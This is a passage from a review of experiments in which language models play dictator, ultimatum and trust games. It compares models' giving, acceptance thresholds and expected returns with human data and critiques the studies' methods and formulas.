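Einwiller and colleagues are somewhat inconsistent about the size of these shifts. They include Llama among the models that became more generous, but then say it did not significantly change its splits. They also say DeepSeek stayed close to half in all settings, although it shifted markedly under its own commercial prompt. It seems fairly safe to conclude that long prompts can raise giving, but the size of the effect in these two models is unclear.

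Gemini was the most sensitive to details. Small changes in wording changed how much it kept, and it became much more generous as the amount grew, whereas people tend to give a smaller share of larger pots. (Polachek and colleagues tested the effect of stakes directly.) Gemini also gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Both names refer to the same currency, so no view about fairness could justify the difference. Testing only one name would have given a misleading picture of Gemini's generosity.

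Einwiller and colleagues also counted words in the free-form replies that signal a justification, such as "because" and "therefore". DeepSeek used more of them, and a wider variety, when it proposed an equal split than when it favoured one side. The researchers interpret this as a sign of deeper reasoning. That inference seems weak, because a model can write "therefore" without reasoning its way to the answer.

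### Models against people

Wang and colleagues compared four models with human data from *A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023). That earlier study compared chatbots with 88,595 people, mostly college and high school students, who had played economic games on a classroom platform.

| Player | Dictator gift compared with people | Spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Higher, always 50 dollars | 0.054 |
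| DeepSeek-V3 | Higher | 0.030 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Higher | 0.110 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No significant difference | 0.218 |
| People | – | 0.231 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the answers divided by the permitted range, averaged over the dictator game and four other decisions. Answers from Llama alone varied almost as much as those of a whole population. GPT-4o gave exactly half in all 100 trials, so the prompt's example of giving away 40 dollars evidently did not reduce the amount it gave.

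DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5 7B appear in both studies. Qwen looks selfish in Einwiller and colleagues' study, which compares it with other models, most of which give half or more, and generous in Wang and colleagues' study, which compares it with people, who give much less. Qwen can easily give less than most models but more than people. The studies also used different pots and temperatures, so their results needn't match exactly.

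Wang and colleagues also replaced the open question with a menu of 21 amounts from 0 to 100 dollars. The menu significantly changed 11 of the 20 results across the four models and five decisions, so they recommend open questions.

A menu with only two options can be even less informative. *General Social Agents* (2025) used six games from a 2002 experiment by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which the dictator chooses between two fixed splits labelled "Left" and "Right". People's choices were fairly balanced, but a model without extra instructions strongly favoured "Right" in nearly every game. This could reflect the payoffs, or a bias towards the label or the second position. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found that moving an option within a menu of investments could change how strongly a model favoured it. Experimenters can check for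 such biases by swapping the two options.

### Earlier models and the equal split

Equal splitting goes back at least to GPT-4. Mei and colleagues ran the dictator game 30 times each on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 gave exactly half every time. GPT-3.5 varied more, and gave significantly more when asked to explain its choice or told that a game host was watching. Both models always gave something, although many people gave nothing.

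*How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to the leading models of mid-2024, with 50 valid answers from each. Most of the answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 were again 50 dollars. Over all the games in the study, a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 came closest to the human distribution, probably because its answers were more varied, but the match still wasn't very close.

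Both studies also ran a "Turing test", in which the experimenters drew one choice from the model and one from a person, and checked which was more common among people. As Mei and colleagues point out, a model that always made the most common human choice would win or tie every time. In Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o passed the test in the dictator game despite giving the same answer 100 times. Passing shows that a model's individual answers are common among people, but reveals little about whether its answers vary as people's do.

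Mei and colleagues then looked for a preference that would explain the choices. Their first formula adds the player's own payoff, with weight $b$, to the partner's payoff, with weight $1-b$. Across all the games, $b = 0.5$ best fitted the chatbots' choices and $b = 0.6$ best fitted people's.

This formula can't explain an equal split in the dictator game. With $b$ above 0.5 the dictator should keep everything, and with $b$ below 0.5 she should give everything away. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, because every split adds up to 100 dollars. Mei and colleagues therefore also used a version with square roots, in which each extra dollar matters less to a player who already has many. For a gift of $g$ dollars out of 100, it is:

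$$U = \left(b\sqrt{100-g} + (1-b)\sqrt{g}\right)^2$$

The gift that maximises this is:

$$g = \frac{100\,(1-b)^2}{b^2 + (1-b)^2}$$

A dictator with $b = 0.5$ gives 50 dollars, one with $b = 0.6$ gives about 31, and one with $b = 1/3$ gives 80. Because the formula allows gifts above half, it can describe the very generous answers from Grok and Gemini that inequality aversion rules out. But it would need a different $b$ for "BTC" and "Bitcoin", and then $b$ only restates the size of the gift.

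A model that splits money equally may simply be halving any sum it is given. A variant in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* could help distinguish this from an attempt to equalize payoffs, because the other player receives only 25 cents for each dollar the model gives up. With 100 dollars to divide, a model that halves any sum would give up 50, leaving payoffs of 50 and 12.50. A model that equalizes payoffs would give up 80, leaving both players with 20.

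### Models released in 2026

The models in these experiments date from 2023 to spring 2025, and several generations have appeared since. A search found no experiment in which a model released in 2026 freely divides a pot as dictator, though one may exist. It did find two similar experiments.

The first, *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026), covers three Claude models (Opus 4.8 and two versions of Sonnet), DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5. Each model reads a short donation scenario and decides whether to give or keep, usually 24 times per condition. The experimenters first adjusted the wording for each model so that it would neither always give nor always keep in a reference condition. This makes the effects of other changes easier to detect. But the rates of giving then partly reflect the chosen wording, so they can't be used to rank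 the models by generosity or to compare them with the 50% of older models.

In the second, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out written strategies for dictators, such as "always share" or "share only with those who would share with you". GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 repeated the task as a check. The model reads both players' strategies and decides whether the dictator shares equally or takes everything. If it takes everything because the strategy is selfish, it is following instructions correctly, so its decisions don't show what it would give by default.

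New dictator results might also be a poor guide to how these models play other games. Cook and colleagues estimated models' inequality aversion from dictator-style choices. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), who cite that work in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated models' preferences, including those about inequality and others' payoffs, from 15 standard choice tests. These estimates did not consistently predict how the same models behaved in three games about shared resources and group contributions, though estimates from one of those games did help predict play in the others. In all three games, a player's payoff also depends on what others do, which a dictator does not have to consider.

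## Ultimatum games: what models offer and what they refuse

The responder in an ultimatum game can refuse an offer, unlike the recipient in a dictator game. The game therefore measures both the share a model offers as proposer and its *threshold*, the lowest share it will accept as responder.

Experimenters measure the threshold, the lowest offer a model will accept, in two ways. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, ran each game 100 times and took the lowest offer that the model accepted more than half the time. Wang and colleagues, and Araujo and Uhlig, asked the model for its minimum. Asking is quicker, but the model might respond to an actual low offer differently from how its stated minimum implies.

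### Refusing money as a verdict

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, list fairness, norm violations and self-respect as concerns that can make it rational for a responder to refuse money. A responder who rejects an offer is therefore judging it as well as playing the game, and she gives up the money she was offered.

Slightly unfair offers are the most expensive to punish. When the players are splitting 100 dollars, refusing an offer of 20 costs the proposer 4 dollars for each dollar the responder gives up, while refusing 40 costs the proposer only 1.50. A responder may well think 40 dollars is unfair and accept it anyway. If the lowest offer she accepts is 20, she finds anything lower unfair enough to pay to punish, but she may or may not think 30 is fair.

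The lowest offer a model accepts therefore can't replace a direct verdict when calculating the player-judge gap. A model that offers 50 dollars out of 100 and accepts 1 would get a gap of +0.49, even if it says, when asked, that only an equal split is fair.

Most of the models tested so far are less willing than people to refuse an offer. If anything, they should be more willing, because a model loses nothing real by refusing, just as it loses nothing real by giving up points in the punishment experiments.

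### Six models, four pots and two kinds of opponent

Araujo and Uhlig ran the most detailed experiment on the proposer and responder roles. They used pots of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000 and told the model whether each side was a person or an AI. Half of the proposer prompts made the model a player by giving it the money ("You have $10 to distribute"), and the other half made it an adviser to a user who had the money and asked how much to propose. The responder prompts had the same split.

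These are the averages over all conditions:

| Model | Share offered | Lowest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a 32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

People offer about 40% and often reject offers below 20%.

Araujo and Uhlig sort the models' answers into three modes. In "Spock mode", named after the Star Trek character, the model maximises its payoff, so it offers very little and accepts almost any offer. In "human mode", it makes roughly equal offers and refuses low ones. They had expected these two modes but were surprised by the third, "altruistic mode", in which the proposer gives away considerably more than half. The same model can switch from one mode to another between conditions.

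Llama 3.3 70B's average offer of 44% is similar to what people offer, but the model rarely made offers close to that average. With a 10-dollar pot and an AI opponent, it offered about 92% when the money was its own and recommended offering about 20% when the money belonged to a user. DeepSeek, GPT-5 mini and the small Llama also proposed less as advisers than as players, by 5 to 13 percentage points.

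The change of role may not cause all of this. The adviser prompts begin with "I need your help with an economic problem", and the player prompts contain no such phrase. The mention of economics might by itself push a model towards the textbook answer.

Offers also depended on whether the responder was human. DeepSeek offered human responders 27 points more, the small Llama 13 more, and GPT-5 mini and Mistral 7 more each. The large Llama's offers hardly changed, and Gemma offered people 24 points less. By contrast, human participants in *Ultimatum bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, 2024) treated human and algorithmic opponents much alike, although they gave up more money when an algorithm's earnings went to a person.

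Most of the models offered a smaller share of larger pots. For each tenfold increase in the pot, the share fell by 13 points for the small Llama, 9 for the large one and 5 for DeepSeek and Mistral. GPT-5 mini's offers didn't change with the size of the pot, and Gemma's rose by 6 points because it advised users to give away more of a larger pot. The small Llama's offers fell by about 40 points between 10 and 10,000 dollars, compared with less than 6 points across the whole range of pots in the human meta-analysis.

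These effects also depend on each other. As a player, DeepSeek offers a person about half of any pot. When its opponent is another AI, its offer falls from about 54% of a $10 pot to about 6% of a $10,000 pot, according to the fitted regression. Regressions that include every combination of pot and player types explain 84% to 94% of the variation in four of the models, but only 29% in GPT-5 mini and 14% in Mistral. Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models are predictable, but they used one wording per condition, so this may hold only for these prompts.

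Five of the six models are small enough to run on a laptop, and the extreme generosity came from three of those. Gu (2026), in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated the experiment with five consumer products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini. Each offered an average of between 30% and 47%, and none showed the extreme modes. Gu credits post-training with moving the models towards human norms. But consumer products also run larger models behind long system prompts, and Einwiller and colleagues found that such prompts alone can change how much a model gives. Whatever the cause, average offers above half look more like a feature of particular open models than of language models in general.

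### What an offer of 60 dollars costs

A proposer who wants money has to weigh what she keeps against the chance of rejection. If $p(x)$ is the chance that the responder accepts $x$ dollars out of 100, her expected payoff is:

$$(100 - x)\,p(x)$$

The acceptance rates in this table are invented to show the calculation:

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Acceptance rate (invented) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
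| 20 | 80 | 40% | 32 |
| 30 | 70 | 70% | 49 |
| 40 | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| 50 | 50 | 98% | 49 |
| 60 | 40 | 100% | 40 |

Proposers earn the most on average by offering 40 dollars. Offering 50 earns them 5 dollars less on average, which a cautious proposer might accept for the lower risk of rejection. Offering 60 earns them 14 dollars less than offering 40, even though every responder accepts.

That last result depends little on the exact acceptance rates. An offer of 60 earns more on average than an offer of 50 only if $40\,p(60)$ is larger than $50\,p(50)$, so the proposer has to believe that fewer than 80% of responders accept an equal split. Inequality aversion can't explain those rejections. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula everyone accepts 50, because the lowest acceptable offer approaches half as $\alpha$ grows but never reaches it.

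Araujo and Uhlig read the models' rationales for their offers and found that many models treat rejection as the main danger and concede money to avoid it. The models mostly mention "fairness" as a means of getting the offer accepted. The abstract of the revised paper now states that the altruistic offers reflect the risk of rejection and describes this reasoning as puzzling to a human observer.

In one rationale, Mistral advises a user to keep 1 dollar and give 9 to an AI responder to make a non-zero outcome more likely. This maximises expected money only if the responder is less than a fifth as likely to accept 5 dollars as to accept 9. Yet Mistral's own average acceptance threshold is 47%, so a responder like Mistral would usually accept 5. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) notes that people can reject even an extremely generous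 offer because they find it manipulative.

So the model might be trying to avoid rejection no matter how much it has to give up, or the rationale might be a justification that has little to do with how the model chose the number. Araujo and Uhlig warn against taking rationales as proof of coherent optimisation. Some rationales get the game wrong, for instance by recommending tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, when there is only one round.

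Behavioural evidence also counts against strategic caution as a general explanation, since half of the ten models studied by Polachek and colleagues offered no more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game.

### How much payoff proposers forgo

Araujo and Uhlig also estimate how much money the proposers' offers cost them. They assume that the responder has a fixed threshold $t$, so the best possible payoff from 100 dollars is $100 - t$. The forgone share is then:

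$$\frac{(100 - t) - \text{actual payoff}}{100 - t}$$

For a human responder, the analysis sets the acceptance threshold $t$ at 25. A proposer who offers 50 then gives up a third of the best payoff, one who offers 60 gives up 47%, and one who offers 24 gets nothing because the responder rejects the offer. For an AI responder, $t$ is the same model's average threshold in that condition.

| Model | Player against AI | Player against human | Adviser against AI | Adviser against human |
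|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 60% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65% | 80% | 86% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28% | – | 100% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 97% | 50% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 11% | 65% | 45% | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47% | 77% | 56% | – |

Araujo and Uhlig conclude that models forgo a large share of the payoff, and generally a larger one when the responder is human. They suggest that post-training may have made models too polite. The pattern mostly holds when models act as players. Four clearly forgo more against humans, while the large Llama forgoes about the same. The pattern is less regular when models act as advisers. DeepSeek forgoes far less against humans, and GPT-5 mini does about equally badly whether or not the responder is human.

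A bigger problem for the politeness explanation is that the measure combines losses from offers that are too generous with losses from offers that are too low, and excessive politeness can't explain the low offers. GPT-5 mini as player offers people about 17% to 19% on average, which is below the assumed threshold of 25%, so much of its 60% loss must come from offers that are too low. DeepSeek as adviser recommends giving an AI about 10%, but its own threshold in that position is higher at every pot size, so every offer it recommends fails by this measure.

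The change of threshold also creates part of the human effect. Against another AI, Mistral faces its own threshold of about 48%, so a proposer who offers 52% forgoes 8% of the best payoff. The same offer to a person, whose assumed threshold is 25%, forgoes 36%. Mistral offers people more, so some of its increase is real, but the table makes the difference look larger than it is.

People would also do badly on this measure. A typical human offer of 40% forgoes a fifth of the payoff, although it may be close to the best offer when the responders are real people, some of whom reject 30%. Gu reports losses of 25% to 63% for the consumer products, whose offers were all within the normal human range. Forgoing payoff is therefore a weaker criticism of the models than it sounds, though the losses are real for a business that delegates bargaining to one.

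### Giving much and demanding little

Three sets of experiments found low acceptance thresholds. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B accepted less than people did, but DeepSeek-V3 did not. GPT-4o set its minimum at 1 dollar out of 100 in all 100 runs. Four of Araujo and Uhlig's six models had average thresholds below 20%. Corazzini and colleagues found that Gemma 7B accepted any positive offer, although its own offers averaged 46% to 48% when the prompts gave the players a gender.

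Steering can change these thresholds. When Tak and colleagues steered Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model, towards sadness or disgust, it rejected more unfair offers, as people in those moods do. So at least this model can refuse money, and the low thresholds of other models don't necessarily mean that they can't.

Among people, low demands usually go with selfishness. Ferraz and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which people with more selfish personalities were less likely to offer an equal split and more willing to accept 20% from a proposer who kept 80%. The generous models with low thresholds combine the selfish person's tolerance with the fair person's offers. At least three kinds of motive could be behind that:

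| Motive | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness: unequal splits are bad | About half | About half | Well above zero |
| Other party first | Half or more | Half or more | Close to zero |
| Selfish, but expects responders to insist on fairness | Nothing | 40% to 50% | Close to zero |

Because of the last row, the ultimatum game alone can't show that a model is generous. But GPT-4o also gave 50 dollars every time in the dictator game, so it wasn't playing selfishly.

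The remaining explanations are fairness and putting the other party first. The weighted sum that Mei and colleagues fitted, with weight $b$ on the player's own payoff, is a simple version of the second. Under it, accepting 1 dollar out of 100 is worth $b + 99(1-b)$, which is positive for every $b$ from 0 to 1, while rejecting is worth zero. A player with this preference never refuses a positive offer, because refusing hurts the person whose payoff it values. GPT-4o's threshold of 1 dollar fits this preference well but fits inequality aversion poorly, since accepting a split of 1 and 99 would then require an $\alpha$ of about 0.01 or less.

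Corazzini and colleagues reach a similar view of Gemma 7B by estimating the two parameters of that formula. They get 0.45 for $\alpha$, the dislike of being behind, and 0.54 for $\beta$, the dislike of being ahead. For people, they quote 0.6 to 1.0 for $\alpha$ and 0.2 to 0.3 for $\beta$, so $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$ in people but smaller in the model. They describe the model's fairness as biased towards the other player's benefit.

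Neither estimate is very secure. Their pots ranged from 2 to 10 units and offers were whole numbers, so the smallest positive offer from a pot of 4 is a quarter of the pot. A responder who accepts it could have any $\alpha$ from zero to 0.5. The true $\alpha$ may therefore be much lower than 0.45, which would strengthen their point. The estimate of $\beta$ is doubtful because they infer it from ultimatum offers, which may also reflect fear of rejection.

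A defender of the fairness explanation can reply that separate norms govern dividing and refusing. A model could follow a norm of splitting the money evenly without following one that requires a badly treated responder to reject the offer and leave both players with nothing. People have no clear norm for the responder either. On this view, a threshold of 1 dollar shows only that the model doesn't punish unfair offers.

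Some models do punish, though, when someone else is the victim. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, all four models paid to punish unfair dividers more often than people did. But these are mostly different models from the ones that received unfair offers themselves, so the results are not strong evidence that models treat other people's losses differently from their own. DeepSeek-V3 is the one clear overlap, and it behaved as a fairness motive predicts. It punished often as an observer, and it was the only model in Wang and colleagues' study whose threshold wasn't lower than people's.

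An experiment on a model's internals also supports the fairness explanation. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* identified a pattern of internal activity that separates Llama 3.1 8B playing a generous dictator from the same model playing a selfish one. Adding this pattern while the model played other games without a persona raised both its offers as proposer and the lowest offer it would accept. Subtracting the pattern lowered both. If the pattern represented putting the other party first, adding it should have lowered the lowest offer the model would accept.

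The evidence comes from one small model, and "generous" may be the wrong name for the pattern. As dictator, the model gave 49% with the generous persona, 46% with no persona and 22% with the selfish persona, so the pattern may mostly mark the difference between splitting evenly and keeping most of the money. It might also just raise any amount of money the model names. The experimenters checked for this with three reasoning puzzles and found almost no change in the answers, but a puzzle with one correct number is a weak test.

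Gu found that all five consumer products set a threshold for accepting an offer 11 to 26 points higher when they acted for a person than when they acted for themselves. They also offered 4 to 25 points more to a human responder than to an AI. Gu takes this as evidence that post-training leads models to behave as if they were human. A simpler explanation is that they give more weight to a person's payoff than to an AI's, whichever side of the bargain the person is on. That would explain why a model accepts a worse split for itself than for its user, and it is closer to putting people first than to disliking inequality as such. Araujo and Uhlig's models were less uniform. The small Llama demanded about 30 points more on a person's behalf, while DeepSeek and the large Llama demanded about 10 points less.

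## Trust games: what models send and what they return

Like an offer in the ultimatum game, a transfer in the trust game can be generous or strategic. The sender may want the receiver to have the money, or she may hope to get back more than she sent. The amount sent, often called "trust", measures trust only after the part sent out of generosity is subtracted.

### Separating trust from generosity

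Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, introduced a control for motives other than trust. Some participants play the trust game, and others play a dictator game with the same endowment and tripling, in which the receiver can't send anything back. EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics, explains that trust can't motivate a transfer in this dictator game, so the difference between the amounts sent in the two games shows how much of the trust-game transfer depends on expected repayment.

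Suppose a sender has 10 dollars and sends all of it. The experimenter triples it to 30 and the receiver returns 12, so the sender finishes with 12 dollars and the receiver with 18. Suppose the same sender gives 7 dollars in the matched dictator game, where the gift is also tripled, to 21, but the recipient can't return any of it. By subtraction, generosity accounts for 7 of the 10 dollars she sent in the trust game, and trust accounts for the other 3.

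The dictator game has to include the tripling, because giving is cheaper when each dollar given up is worth three to the other player. The square-root formula that Mei and colleagues fitted to chatbots shows how much this can matter. With weight $b$ on the player's own payoff, the best gift out of 10 dollars is now:

$$g = \frac{30(1-b)^2}{b^2 + 3(1-b)^2}$$

A player with $b = 0.5$ gives 5 dollars in the ordinary dictator game but 7.50 when gifts are tripled. An experimenter who subtracted the ordinary gift would count the extra 2.50 as trust.

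The subtraction also assumes that the two motives add up. A sender who would give all 10 dollars out of generosity gets a trust score of zero, even if she also expects a good return. Ashraf and colleagues (2006) point out in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* that Cox used different people in each game, so the method separates the motives in a group average but not in any one person.

The share returned is a cleaner measure of reciprocity because the receiver moves last and, in a single round, gains nothing by returning money. But she might return some because she has 30 dollars and the sender has none. Cox therefore ran a control game in which the second player has the same money but the first player did not choose to send it. EconPort describes how this separates repayment from general concern for the other player. If a receiver returns 12 dollars out of 30 in the trust game and gives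 9 in the control game, only 3 dollars are repayment for the sender's trust.

### GPT-4 with 53 personas

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, had language models play the trust game and a matched dictator game. GPT-4 wrote 53 personas, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background. Models such as GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 then played each persona, writing out the persona's beliefs, desires and intentions before naming an amount. The models are now obsolete, but the study is still useful because it includes the dictator game as a control.

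| Player | Sent in trust game | Given in matched dictator game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Cox's data) | $6.00 | $3.60 | $2.40 |
| GPT-4 | $6.90 | $6.30 | $0.60 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 anticipates repayment much as people do. The direction of the difference supports this conclusion, although the difference is only borderline significant (p = 0.05, one-tailed). The sizes are much less alike, since expected repayment accounts for 40% of what people sent but only 9% of what GPT-4 sent. GPT-4 sent roughly as much as people did, but apparently for a different reason, because it would have given most of the money away even without expecting repayment.

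GPT-4 also gave more than a dislike of inequality can explain. Its average gift of $6.30 leaves the giver with $3.70 and the recipient with $18.90. An inequality-averse dictator would give no more than $2.50, which leaves both with $7.50. GPT-4's giving is consistent with caring about the other player's payoff or the total payoff, as was GPT-4o's low acceptance threshold in the ultimatum game.

Another comparison suggests that GPT-4's choices depended on more than the odds. Each persona could take a fixed sum or accept a 46% chance of a better outcome. When the chance depended on another player's cooperation, 72% of the personas took it, compared with 21% when it was a plain gamble. The human figures were 54% and 29%.

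Every run had a persona, so these results don't show how the models play by default. GPT-4 also sent more when told that it needed to trust the other player and less when told that it must not, while most of the other models responded only to the instruction not to trust.

Xie and colleagues then had 16 pairs of GPT-4 personas play repeatedly. In 14 pairs, the receiver usually returned more than the sender had passed, so the sender gained by trusting. The share returned was also fairly stable from round to round in 14 pairs. For GPT-3.5, the counts were 10 and 9 pairs, respectively. These returns are weaker evidence of reciprocity than one-shot returns would be, because a receiver who expects more rounds has a selfish reason to encourage the sender to keep passing money.

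### Asking the sender what it expects

An experimenter can also ask the sender how much it expects back. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) did this with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They trained copies of it on synthetic articles about people who use AI assistants. Most users wanted to help others in one set of articles and to exploit them in another. The copies then played sender with 10 dollars and, in a separate conversation, estimated how much they would get back if they sent it all.

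With no information about the receiver's past, the copies trained on helpful users expected higher returns than those trained on exploitative users. They also sent more to strangers and to users of AI assistants, consistent with their higher expectations.

The two kinds of copy predicted similar returns but sent different amounts when the prompt described the receiver as an AI-assistant user who had treated ten previous senders well. Both predicted about 15 dollars back from 10, a profit of 50 cents per dollar sent if returns are proportional. The copies trained on helpful users sent about 8.60 dollars, while the others sent only 3.70. A second model, OLMo, showed a similar split even when the prompt gave no record of the receiver's past behavior. Its copies trained on exploitative users predicted a slightly higher return on a full transfer (13.20 dollars against 12.60) but sent a stranger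 1.10 dollars, compared with 3.40 for the others.

Generosity might explain some of the difference, because the Qwen copies trained on helpful users also tended to give AI-assistant users more in the matched dictator game. But another control, in which Kumar and colleagues gave the receiver a record of ten exploitative exchanges, points to something besides generosity. The copies trained on exploitative users sent this receiver 8 cents on average. They sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return, although the other participant would still keep whatever the device didn't return.

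The prospect of repayment was equally poor in both cases, and the money would go to the same participant, but in only one case would a person be choosing to keep it. People, too, trust less when they fear betrayal. Subtracting a dictator gift can't isolate this motive, because nobody in a dictator game can betray the sender. OLMo also sent more to the device, but the difference was smaller (3.50 dollars against 1.50).

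These amounts may not reflect stable preferences. After three exploitative exchanges, both kinds of Qwen copy sent nothing. After ten, those trained on helpful users sent 4.30 dollars, even though they had seen more evidence of exploitation.

The sender's instructions also matter. In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, models played ten rounds against a program that always returned none, half or all of the tripled money. The prompt told each sender to be helpful, maximise profit or seek risk. The table gives total earnings as a fraction of what a sender who knew the program's rule could have earned.

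| Sender and instruction | Program returns nothing | Returns half | Returns everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, maximise profit | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| o3-mini, be helpful | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1, maximise profit | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1, be helpful | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Under the profit instruction, o1-mini scored 1.00, 0.67 and 0.33, the same as a sender who never sends anything, and o3-mini's scores were close. In one transcript, o1-mini reasoned as if there were only one round, where sending nothing is the selfish move. DeepSeek-R1 considered sending a little first to see what came back.

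The "helpful" senders earned more when the receiver was trustworthy, but the instruction did not make them give unconditionally. Against a program that returned nothing, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 sent only about 8 of their 100 dollars over ten rounds. Their prompts included the average return so far, which they evidently used.

A model's stated beliefs also don't reliably predict how it plays when given a persona. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, asked three open models how traits such as age and openness would affect the amount a person sends. The models then played 50 personas with those traits. For Llama 3.1 8B, the median correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.80 when the question was about trust in general, 0.40 when the prompt added the rules of the game, and zero when it asked for dollar amounts. Gemma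 2 27B's correlation was highest, at 0.83, when it was asked for dollar amounts. With only 50 personas, some of these rankings must be noisy, but adding the rules should have improved the predictions if the same belief guided both the models' predictions and their play.

### What models expect receivers to return

Yan and colleagues measured how much repayment 20 models expect, using a procedure that works like a game of telephone:

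1. The experimenters pick a starting return rate between 10% and 90%.
2. A program simulates five past pairs, in which the senders pass 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 dollars. Each tripled dollar comes back with a probability equal to the return rate.
3. The model sees the five results and predicts what fraction of 100 tokens a new receiver will return.
4. The prediction becomes the new return rate. The program simulates five new pairs, and the model predicts again.

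Each model has 270 chains of 30 rounds. Because each prediction is based on only five pairs, it shifts slightly towards the model's own expectation, and these shifts accumulate until the starting rate no longer affects the predictions.

Yan and colleagues describe this expectation by two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which act like dollars returned and dollars kept in imagined past games. (This $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have nothing to do with inequality aversion.) The five pairs involve 75 tripled dollars. If $Y$ of them come back, the new prediction is:

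$$\hat{r} = \frac{\alpha + Y}{\alpha + \beta + 75}$$

With $\alpha = 6.3$ and $\beta = 10.7$, the expected return is 37%, the human average. In a chain that starts with a prediction of 90%, about 67.5 dollars come back in the first round and the prediction falls to 80%. After 20 rounds, less than 2% of the original distance from 37% remains on average. The real chains also settled within about 20 rounds.

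GPT-4.1's predictions of how much receivers would return came closest to the human data. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 predicted that receivers would return less than people do. For Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, the predictions had two peaks, so each model's average would describe neither of the returns it typically predicted.

The human benchmark is a spread of experiment averages, so GPT-4.1 may match it without matching the wider variation between individual people. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on human decisions in economic games and answers to surveys. The general-purpose models predicted averages better than models trained specially on behavioural data, but understated how much people differ.

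Yan and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4.1's expectations predict its own choices as receiver. GPT-4.1 saw one past exchange and then decided how much to return. A calculation based on the formula above combined that exchange with one of three starting expectations to predict the share returned:

| Starting expectation | Typical error in the share | Correlation with GPT-4.1's choices |
|---|---|---|
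| Every return rate equally likely | 0.161 | 0.794 |
| Human data | 0.127 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1's own predictions | 0.119 | 0.823 |

GPT-4.1's own predictions worked best, but they were barely better than the human data. The 0.794 is more interesting because that calculation treats every return rate as equally likely and uses only the one exchange GPT-4.1 has just seen, yet it still tracks GPT-4.1's choices well. So GPT-4.1 seems to return roughly what it has just seen another receiver return. That exchange would influence a player with a firm rule about repayment much less. However, showing a past exchange may itself encourage imitation, and the test covers only one model.

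In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues changed the description of the sender and asked GPT-4.1 what the receiver would return. It predicted about 18% for a sender who was neither warm nor competent, 20% for one who was only competent, 35% for one who was only warm, and 45% for one who was both. From these percentages and GPT-4.1's own ratings of warmth and competence, they could predict its answers for occupations and public figures quite well. Yan and colleagues suggest that people may judge these senders similarly, but they didn't test that on people.

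### What a receiver ought to return

All of these predictions concern what receivers do, not what they should do. Muldoon, Bicchieri and Xiao studied the norm among people in *Trustworthiness is a social norm, but trusting is not*, asking participants whether others would punish various moves in a trust game. Most participants expected most people to punish a receiver who failed to repay a sender's trust, but did not expect them to punish a sender who failed to trust. A gap between how a model plays and how it judges therefore makes more sense for the receiver than for the sender, because there may be no agreed standard for how much to send.

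How language models judge behavior in the trust game is largely unmeasured. A search found no study that asks them what a receiver ought to return, though one may exist. The closest experiment is *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), in which models play the game with changing partners and then publicly evaluate how each partner behaved. But these evaluators have just gained or lost money, and the prompt tells each one to be "self-interested, far-sighted, rational", so their evaluations may be strategic as much as sincere.

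The rating method that Niszczota and Antoniou used for dictator and ultimatum games would transfer easily. The question could be:

> Player A has 10 dollars and player B has none. They are strangers and will never meet. A sends all 10 dollars to B, and the experimenter triples them, so B now has 30 dollars. How appropriate would it be for B to return 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 dollars to A? Rate each amount from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate".

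The experimenter should then ask again with A sending only 5 dollars, and allow B to return any multiple of 2.50. One amount isn't enough, because different rules can recommend the same return:

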